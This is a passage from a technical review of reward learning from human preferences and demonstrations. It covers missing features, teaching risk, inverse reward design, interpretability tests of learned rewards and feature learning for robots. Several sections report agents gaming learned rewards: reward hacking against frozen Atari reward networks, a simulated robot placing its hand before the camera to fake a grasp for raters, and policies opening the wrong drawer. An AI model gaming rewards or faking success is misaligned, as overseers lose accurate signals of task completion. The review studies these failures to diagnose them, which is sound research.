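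With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than standard preference learning in all six tasks, though the gap was tiny in two. In a grid with lava to avoid, IMPEC scored 17.7 and the standard method scored 8.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence is modest. Over 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method failed six times (p = 0.08). A method that chose informative pairs without building a ranking also failed six times, so active questioning alone brought no benefit.

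The standard method became as consistent as IMPEC when it had 1,500 comparisons. Chen and colleagues count this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they leave out the questions IMPEC used for sorting. With those included, IMPEC's total is 300 questions, and the standard method used five times as many. IMPEC may also be sensitive to rater mistakes, since one wrong answer can misplace a recording and create many false comparisons. The experiments had little noise, and the inputs were short lists of numbers.

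Hwang and colleagues instead ask the rater for a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a vector, and the method splits the network's description of each clip into a part along that vector and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the choice by itself. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainder to give both clips the same reward, so that colour can't explain the choice. With images and all four tasks, this raised average accuracy after the colour swap from 71% to about 98%. In a smaller test with state inputs, accuracy on Pick was 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, compared with 54% for the ordinary single-task reward.

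A program wrote these reasons, and in the cube tasks they always named the right feature. Real raters may be vague or wrong about why they chose a clip. The study does support a better way to test rewards, which is to measure their accuracy on a task they were not trained on. In a separate set of simulated robot tasks, this accuracy correlated at 0.92 with the success of the resulting policies, though that figure comes from only a handful of methods.

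## What happens when a relevant feature is missing or wrong?

Deleting irrelevant inputs protects a learned reward from distractors, but if a relevant feature is deleted or overlooked, the learner can match the expert on every listed feature and still behave differently on the missing one. In the driving example with two features, the expert averages 0.9 for being in the right lane and 0.1 for being off the road. Suppose the true reward also penalises tailgating, with a weight of −1, but nobody listed that feature. The expert never tailgates, but the learner could match both averages exactly and still tailgate half the time.

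The guarantee for feature matching covers only the listed features, so the learner loses 0.5 of reward per step undetected. Abbeel and Ng's loop stops at this point, and more demonstrations would only make the estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 more precise.

### How large the loss can be

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, bound this loss with a number they call the teaching risk. They scale the true weights w* so that the vector has length 1. If the learner has some of the true features and lacks the others, the teaching risk ρ is the length of the part of w* that belongs to the missing features. More generally, the learner may receive linear combinations of the true features, Aφ(s) for some matrix A, and then

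$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\ \lVert v\rVert \le 1} w^* \cdot v$$

A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in the true features that leaves the learner's inputs the same. The teaching risk is the most reward that such a change can add if its length is at most 1. It is 0 if no such change affects the reward, and 1 if the reward depends only on what the learner cannot observe.

If the learner matches the expert perfectly on its own inputs, then

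$$|w^* \cdot \mu_E - w^* \cdot \mu_L| \le \rho\,\lVert \mu_E - \mu_L \rVert$$

where the feature expectations μ now include the missing features. Suppose the true weights in the driving example are 0.5 for the right lane, −1 for being off the road and −1 for tailgating. This vector has length 1.5, so the scaled weights are 0.33, −0.67 and −0.67, and ρ is 0.67. Expert and learner differ only in tailgating, by 0.5, so the scaled loss is at most 0.33. Multiplying by 1.5 to undo the scaling gives 0.5, which is exactly what the learner loses.

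The learner can't do this calculation, because it knows neither the true weights nor how often it tailgates compared with the expert. A teacher who knows the true reward can compute the teaching risk, ρ. Haug and colleagues give a bound that such a teacher can use, which replaces the unknown distance with the largest distance between any two policies and adds a term for imperfect matching. This bound is loose. In the driving example it allows a loss of up to 1.73 per step, although a learner that matches the two listed features can lose at most 1. The bound was also loose in their experiments on grids with 100 features, where the learner often performed well even when the teaching risk was fairly large, though its performance varied less as the risk fell.

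Perfect demonstrations can even be the wrong choice when the learner can't observe a relevant feature. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that observes only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes to the right end and moves back and forth between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75. A learner that does the same at the left end visits the middle cell equally often, so it matches the demonstration on the only feature it observes but averages −0.75. A teacher who instead moves between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour earns less but improves the learner's worst case to −0.25, the average for the mirror image of that policy.

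The alternative is to give the learner another feature, for example by fitting a car with an extra sensor. Haug and colleagues tested a teacher that always adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most. On small grids with a few very good cells and a few obstacles, it usually started with the feature for one of these. It did much better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner with every candidate feature. The teacher still has to know the true reward and have the right features to offer.

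### Hiding the food

Tien and colleagues tested a missing feature in their Feeding task. When the reward network received all the causal features, the resulting policy succeeded in 97.3% of trials. When it received no information about the food, success fell to 4.0%. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in their main experiment, probably because this reward network was larger.)

An agent with the same restricted view succeeded in 99.0% of trials when trained on the true reward, so the robot didn't need to observe the food to feed someone. A policy can choose good movements without counting pieces of food, because moving the spoon steadily towards the mouth can be enough. But a reward function has to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, and a spoon near the mouth is in the same position whether it is full or empty.

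When its inputs left out the food, the network put more weight on the others. These included part of the gap between spoon and mouth, which matters to the task, and an irrelevant joint angle. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Leaving out a causal feature can therefore also make a reward rely more on distractors.

Unlike the rewards learned from noisy labels or with a larger network, this reward was far from the true reward even on its own training data. Its EPIC distance there was 0.684 (a correlation of about 0.06), compared with 0.165 for the reward with all the causal features. Researchers who knew the true reward could have caught this error before training an agent.

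### When the inputs are there but the concept is not

In Itch Scratching, the learned reward failed even though no relevant feature was missing. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the previous contact, and presses no harder than a set limit. The reward network received the positions and forces needed to check all three conditions, including those from the previous time step. Tien and colleagues tried using more comparisons, using larger networks and removing the distractors, all with error-free labels, but the robot still didn't learn to scratch.

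Then they added one input, "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just made a successful scratching motion. Performance increased drastically, according to their graph. The agent also stayed closer to the training data, as measured by a symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, which fell from 15.6 to 8.6. This divergence is zero when two sets of data have the same distribution.

In a sensitivity test of the reward learned without the indicator, each input had a nearly constant effect over the whole trajectory. In the true reward, the effect depends on the situation. For example, moving the tool sideways is valuable only while it touches the itch, and pressing harder is bad only beyond the limit. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learned simple correlations with a few inputs, which held throughout the recordings, and so never learned the combination.

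The experiment shows that a list of inputs can contain all the necessary information and still be a poor basis for learning. But it doesn't show that people could supply features like the "scratched" indicator for tasks they find hard to specify, because an engineer who can program that indicator has already written much of the true reward by hand.

### Lava that looks like a target

Good features can also fail when the agent meets something the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt to grass, so the intended rewards are +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer forgets that there might be lava. The training map has none, but 5% of the cells in the test maps are lava.

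The robot doesn't know the terrain types directly. For each cell it receives 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways to turn these readings into a reward:

- **Raw readings.** They took 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target, and used linear regression to fit a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to the intended rewards.
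- **Classifier features.** They trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target, and gave each label its intended reward.

The researchers then counted how many runs entered lava. The rewards built on the classifier did worse with every planning method they tried, though the paper shows the results only as a graph. The classifier has to give each lava cell one of its three labels, one of which is "target", worth +1. Even occasionally labelling lava as a target can lead the robot into it, because the robot is looking for targets. If a map has five lava cells and each has an independent 20% chance of being mislabelled as a target, the chance of at least one false target is 67%.

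One of the planning methods took the designer's reward literally. The others used inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted on the training map. Other rewards that would have produced the same behaviour on that map are then about equally likely. Suppose one reading measures heat, which is zero for grass, dirt and target. Weights of +1 and −1 on heat fit the training map equally well, but at a lava cell with a heat of 5, they add +5 and −5 to the reward. The robot samples many possible rewards and, at every step, assumes the one that gives the lowest value. It therefore avoids lava even without a lava feature.

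The method worked about as well with raw readings as it did in a simpler version of Lavaland where the robot had an explicit lava indicator. It worked less well with the classifier. It still searched for weighted sums of the 50 readings, but the behaviour it had to fit was now based on the classifier's labels, and there may be no weighted sum that reproduces those labels exactly.

This supports using raw inputs, because summarising the readings as three labels discarded the evidence that lava was something new. But the readings in Lavaland were artificial and suited a linear reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the terrain had been encoded as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values probably would not have represented the true reward well. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

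### Detecting that a feature is missing

Demonstrations often contain evidence that a feature is missing. Under a technical assumption about the set of possible policies, Haug and colleagues proved that if the teaching risk is above zero, the best policy under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. If a person seems to act badly whatever weights the robot tries, the person may care about something the robot's features don't capture.

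Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this idea into a test. They used the maximum-entropy formula, but kept the weights at length 1 and added a separate factor β:

$$P(\zeta \mid w, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(w, \beta)}$$

When β is 0, the person acts at random with respect to these features, and when β is very large, the person almost always picks the best trajectory. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights and uses it as a measure of confidence.

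Suppose a person can take one of three paths, and their rewards under some set of weights are 0, −1 and −2. If the person takes the best path, the formula gives that choice a probability of 33% when β is 0, 67% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3, so a high β fits best. If the person takes the worst path, the probabilities for the same values of β are 33%, 9% and 0.2%, so a β of 0 fits best. The robot repeats this for many sets of weights. If a low β fits best for all of them, it can stop and ask for clarification. An ordinary maximum-entropy fit contains the same information if the length of the weight vector isn't fixed, because that length is then β, and fitted weights near zero mean that the listed features explain little.

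Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. The results depended on what the experimenters asked people to do:

- **Keep away from the laptop.** Ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence.
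- **Keep the cup away from your own body.** The robot had no such feature. It had low confidence in all the weights it considered, as it should.
- **Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position.** Some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Other people passed close to the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence again.
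- **Keep the cup close to the table.** The robot had this feature, but its definition favoured lowering the cup at once and then sliding it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration gave no clear answer, while all 12 together gave the right one.

The third case is the dangerous one, because a listed feature that correlates with the missing one hides the problem. This is the distractor problem again, so more varied demonstrations help here too. The fourth case shows that low confidence doesn't always mean a missing feature. It can also come from a wrong model of how people behave, and the method cannot distinguish that from wrong features.

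People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. For each push, Bobu and colleagues calculate the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. If a person pushes mostly sideways and the cup comes slightly closer to the table, a much smaller push straight down would have lowered it as much, so the person probably wasn't trying to lower the cup. The robot then changes its weights less.

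In a user study with 12 participants, people sometimes corrected something the robot had no feature for, such as the angle of the cup. In those cases, the robot's trajectories ended up significantly closer to the desired ones with this method than with one that learned from every push. When the robot did have the right feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with this method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. The method stops the robot from changing its weight on height when someone straightens the cup, but it doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

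This kind of detection becomes harder as the reward function becomes more flexible. With a weighted sum of three features, few behaviours fit well by accident. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that in a more expressive set of rewards, some reward may always explain a single demonstration, so the robot needs many diverse demonstrations to rule out every wrong explanation. A neural network that takes pixels as input is an extreme case. It is less likely to lack the relevant information than a short list of features, but a good fit is weaker evidence that it has learned the right reward.

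More recent work looks for features that the demonstrations have not covered well. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that a feature varies little across demonstrations if people consistently optimise it. If it varies widely, the robot may not have enough evidence about it, so the robot names the feature in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address it. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random or collecting more demonstrations without asking. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to choose which comparisons to show a rater.

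Neither method solves the problem of a truly absent feature. A robot can measure how much a feature varies only if it can already compute that feature, and *Asking Smarter Questions* explicitly assumes a list of candidate features. If tailgating isn't on the list, the robot will never ask about it.

### When the rater lacks the information

The people giving feedback can also lack relevant information. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object using people's comparisons of video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. From that angle, the raters couldn't judge the distance between the hand and the object.

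The labels themselves were wrong here, unlike in Feeding, where the network lacked the information to explain correct labels. Giving the reward network more inputs would therefore not have solved the problem. Even with the exact distance between hand and object, the network would still have had to fit answers that rewarded the appearance of a grasp. Testing it on new comparisons rated from the same camera view wouldn't have revealed the mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could judge depth.

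## What do rewards trained on game screens respond to?

Test accuracy doesn't show whether a reward network for game screens depends on the ball, the background or the displayed score. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined such networks directly, without first training an agent on them. They believed they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions.

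They expected rewards to be easier to understand than policies. In an example they take from the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but knows where the drive will end.

### Gradients, blurs and edited screens

Gradient saliency measures how much the reward would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes this for every pixel at once, producing a heat map of the screen. The method requires no retraining, but it only describes tiny changes to one screen. Suppose a network outputs 1 when the ball is within three pixels of a brick and 0 otherwise. When the ball is ten pixels away, the gradient can be zero everywhere, even though moving the ball close to the brick would change the reward. Gradients are most useful when each pixel carries separate information, but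 an object in a video game covers many pixels, and the reward may hardly depend on any single one.

An occlusion map, which is designed for larger objects, shows how much the reward changes when a program blurs each small region of the screen in turn. The blur removes information about exactly where an object is and, in a stack of successive screens, how it is moving. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that saves computation by blurring groups of five pixels instead of each pixel, and reports that it still produces good maps. The width of the blur has to suit the objects. Blurring also creates screens that the game would never draw, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warn in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that a network's output may mean little for such images.

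Both kinds of map show which parts of the screen the network is sensitive to, but not what it computes from them. A bright patch on the ball could appear whether the network rewards hitting the ball or losing it.

The third method is to edit the screen by hand, for example by removing an object or adding a second one, and compare the network's output with a prediction. These edited screens, called counterfactual inputs, can test a specific guess about the network, but someone has to make the guess first, and the result covers only the edits tried. Michaud and colleagues therefore used maps to form guesses and edited screens to test them.

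Many researchers have skipped the second step. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that relied on saliency maps, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested a popular explanation of play in *Breakout*, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The explanation was that agents learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall, and one map had a bright patch on the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side, the pattern did not carry over to the new tunnel. They used a version of the game that let them move objects, so the edited screens were ones the game could have drawn. Their maps were of agents, but the same methods also produce maps of rewards.

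### No goal block visible

Michaud and colleagues started with a small grid, drawn as a greyscale image of 11 by 11 pixels. In each episode, the goal block was at either the top left or the bottom right. The agent got a reward of 1 when it covered the block and 0 otherwise. The reward network received the images from before and after the agent's move. It learned from an expert's moves, each labelled with the true reward.

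The environment's code computes the true reward by looking for a goal block in the first image and checking whether the agent covers it in the second. But the gradient map showed that the network was sensitive almost entirely to the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a simpler rule that outputs 0 if a goal block is visible in the second image and 1 if none is. The two rules always agree in the training data because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

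Three edited transitions supported the guess:

- With the goal block removed altogether, the output was close to 1. It should have been 0.
- With a second goal block added, the output was close to 0 when the agent reached one of them. It should have been 1.
- With many goal blocks added, the agent again reached one, and the output was a large negative number. It should again have been 1.

In a new grid with goals in both corners, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values everywhere else. Every output had shifted, but reaching a goal still scored highest. Although the network had learned the wrong rule, agents trained on its reward had almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

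Michaud and colleagues imagine a grid where the rule would fail. In it, one object removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to this object, and its true return would be zero.

### The score on the screen

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict the reward from four stacked screens. The label was again the true reward, simplified to 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In *Breakout*, the occlusion map was brightest around the ball. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine shoots at enemies and rescues divers, it was brightest at the displayed score.

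In *Seaquest*, the displayed score changes as soon as the player scores, so the network can detect the reward from any change in those pixels within the stack of frames, without reading the digits. *Breakout* also displays a score, but it changes one time step after the reward, so the screen that the network evaluates still shows the old score.

To test this, the team removed the score from the screen without retraining the networks. The *Breakout* network still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, while the *Seaquest* network's output became much noisier. They then trained agents for ten million steps on the learned and true rewards, with and without the score on the screen. The networks had always seen the score in their own training. These are the true returns:

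| Game | Score on screen | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The returns don't match the maps, which suggest that removing the score should hurt the learned reward in *Seaquest* but not in *Breakout*. In *Seaquest*, the return fell by 24% with the learned reward and 47% with the true reward. In *Breakout*, where the network's output hadn't changed, the falls were 37% and 28%. The true reward is the same whether or not the screen displays it, so part of these falls must have another cause, possibly the change in what the agents saw or variation between runs. The table has one figure per condition and no measure of spread, so it can't isolate the damage done by the shortcut. It does show that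 a reward can lose its main cue and still train a moderately useful agent.

Michaud and colleagues caution that saliency maps treat all changes in output as equally important, even though behaviour depends on how rewards compare. Rescaling every reward changes no decision, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states is a small change that can redirect the agent. They call their methods conservative because the methods highlight many irrelevant differences along with the major ones, and they suggest building on measures such as the EPIC distance, which ignores some irrelevant differences. They also warn that these tests could give engineers a false sense of security, since a network can have problems that none of them reveal.

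Learning the reward was easier for the networks in this study than it usually is, because they were trained on the exact reward for every step instead of people's comparisons. Wrong labels therefore can't explain the shortcuts. But all the training screens came from an expert's play, so in the grid the goal block disappeared only when the agent reached it. Comparisons collected throughout training would cover more situations, so the study doesn't show how common such shortcuts are in rewards learned from people.

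### What hiding the score does

Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in 2017, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did the same in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). For T-REX, which learns from ranked recordings, Brown and colleagues covered the score and the number of lives left, because a network might otherwise just count the digits in the score. They also hid the car's race position in *Enduro*, and the oxygen meter and number of rescued divers in *Seaquest*.

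Hiding parts of the screen can also remove something relevant. The oxygen meter in a submarine game is a possible shortcut, but it is also a causal feature, because a submarine that runs out of air is lost. The masks also have to match exactly between the demonstrations and the agent's own screens. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally covered the score in slightly different places in the two, which reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

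Brown and colleagues made their own maps for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards in each game. They slid a 3 by 3 patch of background colour over each screen and measured the change in predicted reward. They concluded that the networks seemed to be learning relevant features, and many of the maps look sensible. In *Beam Rider*, the network responded to enemy ships and shots. In *Space Invaders*, the screen with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left, although no recording had got that far.

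In *Enduro*, the learned reward responded partly to the odometer, which the mask had left visible. This may be a milder version of the *Seaquest* shortcut, since the distance travelled rises as a race goes well.

The reward for *Pong* favoured long games with no clear winner, although its map looks right, with most of the response on the ball and some on the paddles. A reward for keeping the ball in play and a reward for winning points both depend on the ball, so a map can't distinguish them. In *Hero*, the network also responded to relevant parts of the screen, the player's character and the maze walls, but the agent trained on that reward scored zero.

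### A fixed reward and an updated one

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with an expert player's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them answered by a program with access to the true score. The reward network was nearly the same as in the 2017 method. New comparisons arrived throughout training, and the reward network trained on them after every 100,000 steps.

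They then took the reward network from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though its reward was good from the start. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the true score collapsed. This is called reward hacking, because the agent had found behaviour that earned a high reward from the network without earning a high score in the game.

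Part of the explanation is timing. Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and found that they matched less closely over the shorter ones. Comparing clips only gives information about each clip's total reward, so the network can place the reward a little too early or too late. For example, if every approach to a key in the training clips ends with the agent picking it up, the network could reward the approach instead of the pickup and still get the totals right. An agent could then collect the reward forever by stepping back and forth in front of the key.

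If the reward were still being updated, this behaviour would soon appear in the clips being compared, and the answers would lower its reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the true score during normal training, especially when some labels were wrong, but they saw persistent hacking only when the reward was frozen. They concluded that a person who keeps answering comparisons can effectively prevent hacking in Atari games. However, the frozen networks appear to have come from runs in which the answers were given by a program, which detects a false success every time. In the preliminary test by Tien and colleagues, continuing to collect comparisons did not fix the policy, even when all the labels were correct.

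Real raters introduced other mistakes. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could therefore get more reward by letting the ball past, because the restart offered an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the rater penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. An occlusion map would probably not have revealed either problem, since a good reward should also depend on the ball and the player's character.

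### Camera-based rewards for robots

Researchers still often use saliency maps to study agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to track what agents attend to under different reward functions, and adds behavioural experiments. Researchers have used other tests to inspect current image-based rewards for robots.

Some of these reward models can also answer questions in words. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model that had given 2 out of 5 to a robot that opened a drawer as instructed, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding an object above the towel where it should have placed it. The researchers asked the model to describe the videos in detail to check whether it was describing events that weren't in them. This can reveal that the model misread a video, but a description written after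 the score may not reflect how the model arrived at it.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used edited images in a study of Robometer, a reward model that uses eight camera frames and a written instruction to estimate whether a robot has succeeded. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A simulated robot that hadn't yet trained on any learned reward succeeded in 17% of attempts. In another 14%, it failed but opened the upper drawer further instead. Robometer gave the successes an average score of 0.64 and the wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but higher than a randomly chosen wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time.

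To find out how much of the 0.61 came from the wrong drawer, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state after each attempt, returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, and rendered the frames again. The average for wrong-drawer attempts dropped to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only to 0.61. The simulator draws the edited frames, so they look like ordinary ones, which avoids the problem with blurred screens.

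Luo and colleagues also predict what a change in output will do to behaviour, which Michaud and colleagues could not. Their model assumes that training maximises the reward with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original policy. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each attempt τ by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

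If β is large enough that the policy changes little, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. The averages above imply that the remaining failures score about 0.18. If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score of its type, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer attempts rise from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer attempts become more common even though successes score higher, because both replace the low-scoring failures.

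Training showed the same pattern. With Robometer as the reward, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. With the true outcome as the reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. With the re-rendered frames, the increases were 14.1 and 1.9 points. Wrong-drawer failures still increased when the team rendered the final state again without putting anything back, so the improvement came from putting things back.

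The prediction depends only on which average is higher, so rescaling the rewards would not change it. It held in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the team had made it before training. But the studies covered only two tasks, opening a drawer and stacking a cube, and someone still has to think of the wrong drawer as a possible failure before testing for it. The re-rendered reward also needs a simulator during training, because nobody can put a real drawer back after an attempt and film the same attempt again. The resulting policies can still run on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per reward on the arm, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer and failed the task 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those trained on re-rendered frames.

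## Can the features themselves be learned?

Someone who wants a robot to stay away from a laptop may not be able to write a formula for that distance, but can easily show the robot what near and far look like. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu and colleagues therefore split reward learning into two stages. People first teach the robot each feature separately, then give a few demonstrations or corrections, from which the robot only has to learn how much weight to give each feature.

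A network that learns from raw state has to learn both the features and how to combine them into a reward from the same demonstrations. These demonstrations mostly cover states on good paths, and they show only the combined effect of all the features along a path.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

The method is called FERL, short for Feature Expansive Reward Learning. To teach a robot arm what it means to be close to a laptop, a person and a program take these steps:

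1. The person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the feature no longer applies. The recorded states form a feature trace.
2. The person repeats this in several directions and from several heights.
3. The program splits each trace into pairs of states. In every pair, the earlier state should have the higher feature value. A trace of 31 states, the average length, gives 465 pairs.
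4. A small neural network learns to give each state a number that puts these pairs in the right order.

The network learns the order with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of total rewards. But this only orders the states within each trace, so one trace could run from 10 down to 5 and another from 3 down to 0. FERL assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. It therefore also pairs the starting states with each other and the final states with each other, and trains the network towards a 50% probability that either state in a pair has the higher value. Ten traces give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 of these equal pairs, so the program gives the equal pairs extra weight. If a trace has to start halfway up the scale, the person can enter its starting value as a percentage.

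After learning all the features, the robot fits one weight for each with the maximum-entropy method. It can also start with an incomplete list of features and ask for traces when someone pushes the arm in a way that none of them explains. It then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

Bobu and colleagues themselves taught six features to a real seven-joint arm and tested the learned features on 10,000 states, many far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to the laptop. For a harder feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, the network learned roughly the right pattern but missed the details. Its input was 27 numbers giving the positions of all the joints and objects. When the researchers reduced the input to the nine numbers that mattered for this feature, the network learned the details too.

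Feature teaching therefore has a distractor problem too. Moving the hand away from a laptop also moves the elbow, so the network can order the states by the elbow's position. Adding the hand's orientation, which brought the inputs to 36, made two of the six features significantly worse. With 97 inputs, the networks frequently relied on accidental correlations. Bobu and colleagues tried a program that trained separately on positions and on orientation, then kept whichever worked better on traces it hadn't trained on. It chose correctly about 85% of the time.

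### Does it beat learning from raw state?

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the reward from the 27 positions by the maximum-entropy method. In the easier setting, the robot already had two features and lacked a third. The competing network received the two known features as well, and up to ten demonstrations. FERL received a correction and up to ten traces, each about half as long as a demonstration.

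FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the competing network's at every amount of data. It kept improving with more traces, whereas the competing network showed no such trend with more demonstrations. Paths planned using FERL's reward also scored better on the true reward.

In the harder setting, the robot started with no features. For a true reward with three features, FERL received up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, and the competing network received up to 30 demonstrations. FERL's learned reward was usually closer to the true reward when two or three features mattered. When only height above the table mattered, the competing network also learned a good reward once it had enough data. The two methods' planned paths did not differ significantly across the three tasks combined. The difference was significant when Bobu and colleagues left out the one-feature task, but they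 made that comparison after seeing the first result.

The researchers provided all of this data themselves. They also recruited 12 people, nearly all men and all with a technical background, to teach three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. The errors in their features were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The remaining gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with so few people this is weak evidence of equal quality.

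When the robot lacked only one feature and one of these novice-taught features supplied it, FERL still beat the network trained on expert demonstrations. When all the features came from novices, FERL had no reliable advantage. This comparison favoured the network, because its demonstrations came from experts moving the real arm. But experts also provided the corrections and demonstrations that set FERL's weights, so no novice taught a complete reward.

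### Asking which paths are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into features they can teach one by one. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead shows a person three paths of a robot arm and asks which two are most alike. Two paths that look very different can still be alike in what matters, such as keeping a cup low and away from a laptop.

A network converts each path into a short list of numbers. If the person says that A and B are alike and C is the odd one out, the penalty is

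$$\max\big(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\, 0\big) + \max\big(d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\, 0\big)$$

where d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin. Suppose the list has one number, α is 1, and the network puts A at 1, B at 3 and C at 2. Each term is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, so the penalty is 8. If training moves them to 1, 1.5 and 4, A and B are closer to each other than either is to C by more than the margin, and the penalty is zero.

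The answers don't indicate which path is better, so people with opposite wishes, such as keeping a cup near a laptop or far from it, can share the same learned features. Each person then answers ordinary comparisons, which train a separate reward for that person on top of the shared features.

In the larger of two simulated tests, a path consisted of 2,037 numbers, which the network reduced to six. A program answered the questions using four hidden features. After 100 answers, the learned features were about as useful as those of an untrained network. After 1,000, rewards built on the learned features ranked unseen pairs more accurately than those built on any alternative, including an autoencoder and networks trained on preference comparisons. The untrained network often did better than the preference-trained networks, probably because they had picked up misleading correlations.

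Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each, about paths that differed in height above the table and distance from a laptop. The features learned from all 1,000 answers predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network's did. They also made the rewards for individual participants significantly more accurate, though the improvement was smaller than in simulation. The benefit was almost the same for a person whose own answers the researchers left out of the training.

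Some participants said similarity looked different from different camera angles. Others found it hard to weigh one feature against the other, so their answers may have partly reflected their preferences.

### Saying what matters

A more direct approach is to ask which features affected a choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) start with a list of features and ask people to compare individual features as well as whole options. In their mushroom-picking example, a person might prefer mushroom A overall but prefer the colour of mushroom B. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the training penalty can combine the errors on both kinds of answer.

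People can also describe what mattered to them. Peng and colleagues treat every feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice and create extra comparisons by swapping its values between the options. For example, if a person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first number, the program adds a comparison in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

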